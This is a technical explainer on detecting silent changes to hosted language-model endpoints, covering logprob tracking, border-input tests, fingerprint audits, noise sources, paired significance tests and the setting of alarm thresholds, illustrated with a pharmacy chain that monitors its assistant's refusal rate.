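The example also shows how much information an operator loses by looking only at the text. A fall from −0.50 to −0.56 means the probability of "Hello" drops from about 61% to 57%. To detect that drop by counting how often "Hello" appears, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator would need about 3,000 replies on each side of the comparison.

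Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, performed only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

### The TinyChange benchmark

A test that detects a complete model swap may still miss a light round of fine-tuning. To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, from barely changed to badly damaged. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants. The alterations are of these kinds:

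- ordinary fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, with one real user conversation per step
- the same number of steps with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights
- pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, from about one in a thousand up to all of them
- random noise added to every weight.

The team compared each variant with its original model 1,000 times, and each original model with itself 1,000 times. They mixed the log-probability prompts with other traffic to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server. The score is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with a changed model gives a higher test statistic than one with an unchanged model. A test that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect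 test scores 1.

The team also tested a small quality benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from the MMLU exam set, using the average change in accuracy per question as the statistic.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

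The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the main advantage of logprob tracking over those questions is its lower cost. The cost estimates assume GPT-4.1 prices and, judging by the token counts, only one reply per prompt per hour. At that rate, collecting the ten replies for one side of a test takes ten hours. Collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year for logprob tracking and about $1,460 for Model Equality Testing.

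Logprob tracking had a clearer advantage on small changes. In the pruning tests, it reached an AUC of 0.9 when one in 1,024 weights was removed, the smallest share tested. The algebra questions reached that AUC when one in 16 weights was removed, and Model Equality Testing reached it only when half were removed.

All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. On the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The benchmark's learning rate was very low, so LoRA training at a higher rate may be easier to detect. The benchmark uses small models and contains no quantised versions or edited system prompts, so the ranking of the methods could differ for larger models or for those changes.

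### B3IT: prompts on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which recovers much of the same sensitivity from text alone. A border input is a prompt on which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

Suppose two tokens have equal logits, so the model picks each half of the time, and a small update raises one logit by 0.1. At temperature 1, the favoured token's share rises only from 50% to 52.5%, which is hard to detect. At temperature 0.01, its share rises from 50% to more than 99.99%, and a few replies are enough to reveal the change. If one token's logit had been higher by 1 before the update, the model would have picked that token practically every time at temperature 0.01 both before and after, so the replies would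 not reveal the change.

The paper expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h.

Here τ is the temperature and h is the direction in which the update moves the model's weights. J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights, so Jh gives the rate at which each logit changes along h. Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of a one-hot token drawn from the probabilities p, so hᵀJᵀΣ(p)Jh is the variance of these rates over tokens drawn from p.

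With only two tokens, the formula reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p)d²/τ²,

where p is now the probability of the leading token and d is how fast the update changes the gap between the two logits. Lowering the temperature has opposing effects. It magnifies differences between logits, which is the 1/τ² term, but it also removes randomness from the choice, which shrinks p(1 − p). If one token leads by a gap g, p(1 − p) falls roughly as exp(−g/τ). This is much faster than 1/τ² grows, so the ratio goes to zero. With a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 and the ratio grows without limit.

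These are the values of SNR² for d = 1:

| Temperature | One token leads by 1 | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000008 | 100 |

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) determines how many replies a test needs. For a small update of size ε and a sample of n replies, the best possible test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the update 80% of the time when ε√n × SNR is about 2.5. The number of replies needed is therefore inversely proportional to SNR², and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 on a tied prompt reduces it a hundredfold. This result holds for small changes and large samples, so it explains why ties help but does not predict how well a test with three replies performs. It also assumes that the update moves the tied logits by different amounts, as almost every possible update does.

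The team found many exact ties between tokens, although in theory these should never occur because logits are real numbers. They attribute the ties to numerical rounding and to small variations between runs, which can push either token ahead.

#### Finding and testing the ties

To find border inputs, B3IT sends short prompts, usually one token long, three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If two first tokens are equally likely, three tries produce both 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two tries. In the benchmark, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 candidate prompts qualified, depending on the model.

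The method then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record a baseline. At each later check it sends the prompt again and compares the tokens. The simplest rule raises an alarm if any token appears in one record but not in the other. If k tokens are equally likely, and the baseline and the check contain n₁ and n₂ replies, the false-alarm probability for one prompt is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

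For two tokens, 50 baseline replies and three new ones, this comes to 25%, the probability that three fair coin tosses all land the same way. An operator who used five such prompts and acted on any mismatch would get a false alarm in about 76% of checks.

Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a graded measure in their experiments, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's share in the baseline and in the new replies. If the baseline is an even split between two tokens and three new replies divide two to one, the distance is 1/6. If all three replies are the same token, it is 1/2. Averaging the distance over five prompts reduces the effect of a chance run of identical replies.

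#### Results on the benchmark and on live endpoints

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models of up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 using five prompts and three replies to each. Hourly checks with this setup cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the next-best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, scored 0.61. It needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT also scored 0.87 on models after a single step of fine-tuning. Logprob tracking was still slightly better overall.

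B3IT costs $2.20 for 15 replies an hour, while the $0.14 quoted for logprob tracking covers only one reply an hour. At ten replies an hour, logprob tracking would cost about $1.40, which is much closer to B3IT's cost.

The team searched for border inputs on 131 real endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They chose cheap endpoints, so expensive flagship models are under-represented. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 candidate prompts, and on 76% with 2,000. Including models that produce output only after some reasoning raised the figure to 78%. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock did not expose the reasoning text, so the team could not observe the first token.

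The live monitoring used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, of which 53 had border inputs. Over 23 days of daily checks, the team identified lasting changes on eight endpoints. Together's public changelog corroborates one of these changes, showing that Together redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January 2026. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had recently redirected that model to a newer version, and the team speculates that these two hosts may have done the same.

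Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier log-probability survey. The endpoints and alarm rules differed, so the higher rate doesn't prove that changes have become more common.

### Access, set-up and starting again after a change

Logprob tracking is the cheapest option for endpoints that return log probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Access can also disappear. On 24 September 2025, GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to reject requests for fewer than 16 output tokens, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

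B3IT needs only the model's text output, but the endpoint must accept a temperature at or near zero and must have suitable prompts, called border inputs. The search for border inputs can succeed at one provider and fail at another that serves the same model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found border inputs on Anthropic's API but none on Amazon Bedrock.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that works at ordinary temperatures, called distributional fingerprint auditing. Each prompt asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have characteristic preferences even when told to choose at random. The method sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares how often each answer appears with a stored reference of 1,000 replies per prompt.

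A chi-squared test gives a p-value pⱼ for each of the J prompts, and the method combines them as

C = (1/J) Σⱼ tan[π(1/2 − pⱼ)], and combined p = 1/2 − arctan(C)/π.

A single very small p-value dominates this average. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005, so the four uninformative prompts do not hide the evidence from the fifth.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models in their cost analysis, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048. Hourly audits would cost about $26 to $420 a year, so daily audits are more realistic. However, the substitutions they tested replaced one named model with another, which is a far larger change than a few steps of fine-tuning.

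Other tests require a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a rank-based test that draws one reply per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy. It then ranks the endpoint's reply using the local copy's probabilities. This test can show whether a host is serving an open model faithfully, but customers of a closed model can't run it because they have no copy.

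The methods also differ in what they need after a confirmed change:

| Method | What the endpoint must return | Replies per check | New baseline after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | text | about 250, up to 50 tokens each | about 250 replies |
| Logprob tracking | log probabilities | 10, one token each | 10 replies |
| B3IT | text at a temperature near 0 | 15, one token each | a new search, then 50 replies per prompt |
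| Distributional fingerprint auditing | text | 250 short replies | 5,000 replies |

B3IT needs a new search because an update usually breaks the ties, and a prompt that gives the same token every time is no longer sensitive to the next update. Border inputs also transfer poorly between models. A prompt that is a border input on one model has only 1.07 times the usual odds of being one on a different model, compared with 2.4 times for the same model at another provider.

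Set-up is cheap, averaging $0.0045 per endpoint in the live test, and the search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints. The greater risk is that the updated endpoint has no border inputs, in which case the operator needs a different method. An operator can reduce the delay by finding spare prompts in advance, but the next update may make those unusable too.

### An alarm does not say whether the change matters

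These tests measure a difference between distributions, and a large difference does not necessarily affect users. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, and found a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392). In one pair, Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B wrote incorrect code while a 4-bit version of the same model produced nonsense. The MMD was high because the outputs were so different, but both endpoints had similarly poor accuracy.

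The tests also do not identify the cause of a change. Miao and colleagues found that different system prompts or sampling settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same, and that models vary in how strongly they react. An operator who treats an alarm as proof that the model was swapped may wrongly accuse the provider.

Greater sensitivity makes this problem worse. B3IT can often detect a single training step on one ordinary conversation, a change customers would be unlikely to notice. A small statistic does not guarantee safety either, because LoRA can change a model's behaviour while moving its weights very little.

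The pharmacy chain could run logprob tracking every hour and send its 200 medical probes after each alarm, in addition to the usual morning round. An alarm means that something about the endpoint has probably changed, but if the refusal rate stays near 6%, the chain has no evidence that the model is refusing customers more often. It would still have to test accuracy and tone separately, because the refusal rate measures neither.

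## How much an unchanged model's readings vary

The pharmacy chain's refusal rate averaged 6% during the baseline, but readings on individual mornings ranged from 3% to 9%, so a reading of 8% does not indicate a change. An operator who knows how much readings vary on an unchanged endpoint can tell which differences to investigate and how small a change the monitor can detect.

### Sources of noise

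An unchanged model still picks its words partly by chance, and this sampling is usually the largest source of variation in its readings. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and found that it typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions in comparisons between pairs of models.

An unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The server's kernels add numbers in a different order for small and large batches, and the order affects the result because computers round as they add: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The same prompt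 can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These kernels are slower (42 seconds against 26 in a test on a smaller model). API customers can't choose them, but they can keep replies short, which leaves less room for the wording to diverge.

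Changing the hardware or software has a similar effect. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on 25,282 benchmark questions without changing anything, and the score changed on 1.3% of the questions. Switching to another inference engine, a single chip instead of eight, or an older type of chip changed the score on 2.4 to 2.8% of them. Almost as many answers became wrong as became right, so total accuracy rose by at most 0.14 points. Reasoning models can vary more. Kübler and colleagues cite Yuan and others, who found that accuracy deviated by up to nine points under changes that in theory should have had no effect.

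Individual servers differ too, as Kaplan's rented ones did, and on a hosted endpoint the provider decides which machine answers.

The scorer usually adds less noise. When Kaplan scored the same 600 replies twice, his classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, tested one judge at three temperatures. The judge's agreement with the correct labels varied by at most 0.6 points, whereas minor changes to a judge's instructions can move agreement by 1 to 5 points.

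Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that larger samples don't remove errors that come from the choice of judge. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges made up 43.8% of the variance. A drift monitor that keeps one judge and one scoring prompt avoids most of this problem, because constant errors largely cancel when its readings are compared. The problem remains for anyone who treats 6% as the model's true refusal rate.

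### The null test

API customers can't measure most of these sources separately, but they can measure the combined effect with a null test. They send two complete rounds of probes to the same endpoint, score both in the usual way and subtract one reading from the other. Because the model is the same, any difference is noise. Repeating the test many times shows how large a difference chance can produce. Rounds that alternate within the same hour capture mainly sampling and scoring noise, while rounds a day or more apart also capture the effects of load and routing.

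Kaplan compared two samples from each of 40 combinations of model and settings. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected when nothing has changed. If it had excluded zero in 10 cases, his intervals would have been too narrow and he would have been reporting drift that did not exist.

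*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) reports a small null test by Verne, the company where Arnob is an engineer. Verne sent 150 maths problems to Llama 3.1 8B ten times in one day at temperature 0.7. Accuracy varied by 4.7 points, from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 differed by at least 3 points, so a rule that treated such a gap as a change would have falsely flagged 22% of them. A test that compared the runs problem by problem flagged none. At temperature 0, five runs stayed within 0.67 points of each other, equivalent to one problem. The test covered only one small model at one host, and the 45 pairs overlap because they come from only ten runs.

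### Daily and weekly cycles

A one-day test also can't show whether readings depend on the day of the week. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) tested a dated version of GPT-4o on the same physics task ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. Average scores varied with the time of day, and the daily pattern appeared to differ between weekdays. Weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean.

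Other evidence is less worrying. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, presumably because of lighter load, but its average results were fairly stable over five days. Arnob quotes a statement from Anthropic that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Changing batch sizes could explain some of the GPT-4o pattern, but Kübler and colleagues found errors that cancelled out, which suggests that batch size changes would mostly add scatter rather than lower the average.

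A baseline that covers whole weeks is an easy precaution in case readings vary by day of the week. The pharmacy chain's 14 mornings include each day of the week twice. If the chain later adds a round at 3 p.m., it should record a separate baseline for that hour. An hourly monitor needs at least one full week of baseline readings, and preferably several, so that it can compare a Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings.

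### The smallest change a monitor can detect

A short calculation predicts the noise due to sampling. Suppose each of n independent probes passes with probability p, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A single result has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a reading and the true rate, is the square root of this:

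SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the pharmacy chain's 200 replies and 6% refusal rate, the standard error is 1.7 points. Fourteen readings with that standard error would typically span a little under 6 points, so chance alone can explain the range from 3% to 9%.

When a monitor compares two rounds, both contain noise and the variances add:

SE of the difference = √(2p(1 − p)/n).

To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the monitor raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. A true drift of exactly 1.96 standard errors would trigger the alarm only half of the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. A normally distributed variable stays above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. For 80% detection, the true drift must therefore lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

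minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE of the difference = 2.8 × SE of the difference.

With a pass rate of 90%, the results in percentage points are as follows.

| Independent probes per round | SE of one round | SE of the difference | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many probes. The figures are slightly too low because they ignore the increase in variance as the pass rate falls from 90%. With 100 probes, the smallest detectable fall is nearly 13 points rather than 11.9. Comparing each round with the average of 14 baseline rounds greatly reduces the baseline noise, which lowers the 11.9 figure to 8.7.

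Kaplan notes that the smallest detectable drift becomes 1.16 times as large if an operator wants to detect 90% of such changes instead of 80%, and 1.29 times as large for 95%. A 5% false-alarm rate at every check is also too high for most daily monitors, and a stricter threshold further increases the smallest detectable drift.

### Comparing each prompt with itself

A monitor sends the same probes in every round, but the calculation above treats them as a fresh random sample each time. If a model always passes 90 of 100 probes and always fails the other 10, the formula gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, even though every reading is 90%.

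Wang separates the two components:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance within prompts.

To detect a change on a fixed set of prompts, only the variance within prompts matters. If prompt i passes with probability pᵢ and the monitor sends it K times, the standard error of a reading is

SE = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K)/n.

In Verne's experiment, with 150 problems and an accuracy of 84%, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points, but the ten scores had a standard deviation of only about 1.7. Much of the variance in the formula comes from differences in difficulty between problems, which were the same in every run.

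Pairing means subtracting each prompt's earlier score from its new one before averaging. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Without pairing, two such models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and collecting several replies per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

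The variation between prompts matters again when an operator wants to know whether behaviour has changed on other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the minimum detectable difference for this case. With K replies per prompt on each side, it is

2.8 × √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/n).

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the average within-prompt variances before and after, and ω² is the variance between prompts in the size of the change. If the operator cares only about the fixed set of prompts, the formula omits ω². Miller uses an example with 198 prompts, σ₁² = σ₂² = 1/6 and ω² = 1/9. The right-hand column gives his results, and the middle column applies the same formula without ω².

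| Replies per prompt | Detectable change on these prompts | Detectable change on such prompts in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 points | 13.2 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 7.5 points |

Repeating the prompts helps much less in the right-hand column, because only new prompts can reduce the part that comes from ω². On an unchanged endpoint, no prompt's pass rate changes, so ω² is zero and causes no false alarms. It matters after an alarm, when the pharmacy chain wants to know whether the change measured on its probes also affects its customers' questions.

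Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the operator wants to study the model at that temperature. In his example, the pass rates of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 0 each rate becomes either 0 or 100%, which removes the variance within prompts but triples the variance between them. That increase matters little to a monitor with fixed prompts, but the monitor would be testing the model under settings that customers don't use. For single-token answers, Miller recommends recording the token's probability where the endpoint provides it, because this removes the sampling noise without changing the temperature.

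### A paired test for degraded models

Kübler and colleagues developed their test, a one-sided version of McNemar's test, to check whether a cheaper way of running a model makes it worse. The test counts only flips, which are prompts that pass one time and fail the other. Let b be the number of prompts that passed before and fail now, and c the number that failed before and pass now. If accuracy has not changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads.

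Suppose a monitor sends the same 400 probes in two rounds, and 15 flip from pass to fail while 5 flip from fail to pass. The pass rate has fallen by 2.5 points. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the probability that at least 15 of the 20 would be from pass to fail is 2.1%, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm. If the operator instead treated the two rounds as unrelated samples with a pass rate near 90%, the p-value would be about 13% and the test would not raise an alarm.

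Pairing reduces the standard error so much because, when accuracy has not changed, the variance of the difference is the share of prompts that flip divided by the number of prompts. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for accuracy near 50% and a flip share of 10%, ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

They tested versions of four open models on six benchmarks. They combined the benchmarks in three ways and flagged a version if any of the three p-values fell below 5%. The table shows some of the results, with the p-values from pooling all the questions. The Llama-3.3 70B tests used 20,282 questions.

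| Version | Scores that flipped | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, unchanged rerun | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, older chip | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit model (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | −0.29 | 0.025 |

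The test flagged none of the reruns or hardware and software changes that should have been harmless. Almost the same share of answers flipped in two of the 8-bit versions, but only one lost accuracy. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever many answers changed would have flagged both or neither.

Kübler and colleagues emphasise that they can detect a fall of only 0.3 points, but the evidence for that is weaker than for the larger falls. Using three tests at 5% each could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations. A strict correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, and none of the three p-values for the 70B model with the 8-bit cache was that low. Detecting so small a fall also requires tens of thousands of questions. With 400 probes and a flip share of 9%, the minimum detectable drift would be about 4 points.

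Dropping prompts that never flip can save money. In ten low-temperature runs of a 12,032-question benchmark, the model got 5,604 questions right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions accounted for 86 to 89% of the flips in two quantised versions. Behaviour monitoring calls for more caution, because a harmful request that the model has always refused would reveal a serious failure if the model began to comply.

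McNemar's test takes one pass or fail per prompt. The pharmacy chain has four replies per prompt, so it could average their scores and use the permutation version that Kübler and colleagues provide for scores other than 0 and 1. It would also need a two-sided test to detect falls in the refusal rate as well as rises.

### Paraphrases and repeats

A model tends to give similar results on different wordings of the same question. When each question has m wordings and their results have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the results were independent. For 100 probes made from 20 questions in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3. The 100 probes therefore provide only as much evidence about such questions in general as 33 independent probes would. At a 90% pass rate, the standard error rises from 3.0 to 5.2 percentage points.

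Miller found effects of this size in real benchmarks. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating them as 2,500 independent questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62. On a reading test with many questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

For a monitor, the variance inflation from paraphrasing depends on whether the model's behaviour has changed. Replies to different wordings are still separate random draws, so on an unchanged endpoint the paraphrases add little extra noise to a paired comparison. When behaviour drifts, replies to some questions change much more than others, and replies to all the wordings of a question tend to change together, which inflates the variance. Kaplan's results fit this explanation, with a variance factor of 0.9 in a comparison with almost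 no drift and 3.0 in the one with the largest drift.

Repeats of the same prompt have the same limitation. On day 22 the pharmacy chain recorded 28 refusals instead of the usual 12. Four probes, sent four times each, could account for all 16 extra refusals if the model had always answered them before and now always refuses. The increase would then be strong evidence that the model had changed how it handles those four questions, but almost no evidence about how it handles the other 46.

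To allow for this, Kaplan resamples whole questions. The pharmacy chain could do the same by drawing 50 probes at random, with replacement, from its set of 50, keeping all the replies to each, and recomputing the change in the refusal rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. If the chain had several wordings of a question, it would draw them as a group.

### How long the baseline must be

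Two weeks of readings give a usable average, but they are too few to set a threshold that an unchanged endpoint would cross only once in a hundred or a thousand checks. A baseline that short probably contains no reading that extreme.

Suppose the chain used the highest of its 14 baseline readings as the threshold. If nothing changes, each of the first 15 readings is equally likely to be the highest, so the next one has up to a 1 in 15 chance of causing a false alarm. With n baseline readings the chance is 1 in n + 1, but this is an average over lucky and unlucky baselines. To be 95% confident that the highest reading is a threshold with a false-alarm probability below q, the operator needs enough readings to satisfy

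(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/q.

| False-alarm probability per check | Readings needed | One reading a day | One reading an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 months | 2.5 days |
| 1% | 299 | 10 months | 12.5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 years | 4 months |

The hourly figures assume that readings are independent. If load makes readings from neighbouring hours similar, the operator needs more of them. Even if the readings are independent, 2.5 days would miss most of the weekly cycle.

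An operator can shorten the wait by assuming that the readings follow a normal distribution and setting the threshold three standard deviations above the average, which an unchanged endpoint would exceed in about 0.13% of checks. But a standard deviation estimated from 14 readings is typically wrong by about 20%, so the threshold could easily be 2.4 or 3.6 true standard deviations above the average. The false-alarm probability would then be 0.8% or 0.02%. With 100 readings, the typical error falls to 7% and the range narrows to about 0.07% to 0.3%. The chain could collect 100 readings in two weeks by running seven or eight rounds a day, spread across the hours it wants to monitor.

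## Setting the alarm threshold

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed or late detections. The pharmacy chain can calculate this trade-off for single readings. Suppose each of the 200 replies independently has a 6% chance of being a refusal before the provider's edit and a 12% chance after it.

| Alarm if the reading exceeds | False alarms per year | Chance of an alarm each morning after the change | Average wait for the alarm |
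|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 35 | 95% | 1.0 mornings |
| 10% | 3.4 | 77% | 1.3 mornings |
| 12% | 0.16 | 45% | 2.2 mornings |
| 14% | 0.004 | 16% | 6.1 mornings |

Raising the threshold from 8% to 10% removes nine in ten false alarms and adds only about a quarter of a day to the wait. Raising it from 12% to 14% prevents one false alarm about every six years and adds four days. The chain would therefore do best with a threshold of 10% or 12%, depending on how much trouble a false alarm causes.

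### False alarms per year

Scientists often accept a 5% false-alarm probability for a single test. A monitor that checks every hour runs 8,760 tests a year, so at 5% it would raise 438 false alarms.

The number of real alarms also depends on how often the endpoint changes. The table is based on the log-probability survey's rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, assuming that checks are independent and that the monitor catches every change.

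| False-alarm probability per check | False alarms per year, hourly checks | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per year, daily checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 438 | 0.2% | 18 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 88 | 1% | 3.7 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 8.8 | 9% | 0.4 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 50% | 0.04 | 96% |

With hourly checks and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per check on an unchanged endpoint, only about 1 alarm in 11 is real. The true share is lower, because this figure assumes that the monitor catches every change, and no monitor does.

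The threshold is easier to choose by starting from the number of false alarms the operator can tolerate. With hourly checks, one false alarm a year allows a probability of 1/8,760, or 0.011%, per check. If readings follow a normal distribution, the threshold should be 3.7 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.6 for a one-sided 5% test. The higher threshold reduces false alarms by a factor of 438, while the smallest change that the monitor detects 80% of the time becomes only 1.8 times as large. Real readings may contain more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the operator should check the threshold against a long baseline.

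The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists recalibration, switching to a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending a feature as possible responses. Nine false alarms a year do little harm if each one only makes the pharmacy chain resend its 200 medical probes, but even one may be too many if it takes the assistant offline. The chain can therefore set a low threshold for resending the probes and a much higher one for shutting down the assistant.

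### Several behaviours at once

Suppose the chain tests 20 behaviours every morning, each with a 1% false-alarm probability. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

The chain would have a false alarm on about 66 mornings a year.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the total at 1%, each of the 20 tests is allowed 0.05%, which raises its threshold from 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations. The minimum detectable drift becomes 30% larger, and restoring the original sensitivity would take 1.7 times as many replies.

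The correction works regardless of how the tests depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary when the readings tend to rise and fall together. With a long baseline, the operator can instead record the largest of the 20 standardised readings in each round and set one threshold for that maximum. The operator then doesn't need to estimate the correlations, because the maximum already reflects them.

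When several behaviours change, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is better suited than a Bonferroni correction to identifying which ones. It ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 5%/20, and flags the k behaviours with the smallest p-values. Suppose the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.003 and 0.004, and the others are all above 0.05. A Bonferroni correction with a 5% total has a limit of 0.0025 and flags only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first three ranks are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so it flags all three.

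Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the expected share of flags that are false at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively related. If the endpoint has not changed at all, every flag is false, so the procedure also limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

The chain could also retest flagged behaviours on fresh questions, as Kaplan did with self-interest and oversight. With a 1% limit at both stages, the probability of a confirmed false alarm is about 20 × 1% × 1%, or 0.2% a morning. The chain would run extra probes only after a first alarm. The second test should come some time after the first, because an unusually busy server could otherwise affect both results.

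### Waiting for several exceedances in a row

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several consecutive readings above the threshold. Let p be the probability that a single reading exceeds it, and Eᵣ the expected number of checks until r exceedances in a row. The monitor first needs r − 1 in a row and then one more check, which exceeds the threshold with probability p. Otherwise the count starts again. This gives Eᵣ = (Eᵣ₋₁ + 1)/p, and therefore

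Eᵣ = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pʳ.

On an unchanged endpoint, p is the false-alarm probability per check and Eᵣ is the average run length. After a change, p is the power per check and Eᵣ is the expected detection time. The table uses a false-alarm probability of 5% and a power of 60%.

| Exceedances required | Average run length | With hourly checks | Expected detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 checks | 20 hours | 1.7 checks |
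| 2 | 420 checks | 17.5 days | 4.4 checks |
| 3 | 8,420 checks | 351 days | 9.1 checks |
| 4 | 168,420 checks | 19 years | 16.8 checks |

Requiring three exceedances reduces false alarms from more than one a day to about one a year, but detection takes about five times as long. The extra delay is only seven hours for an hourly monitor but a week for a daily one.

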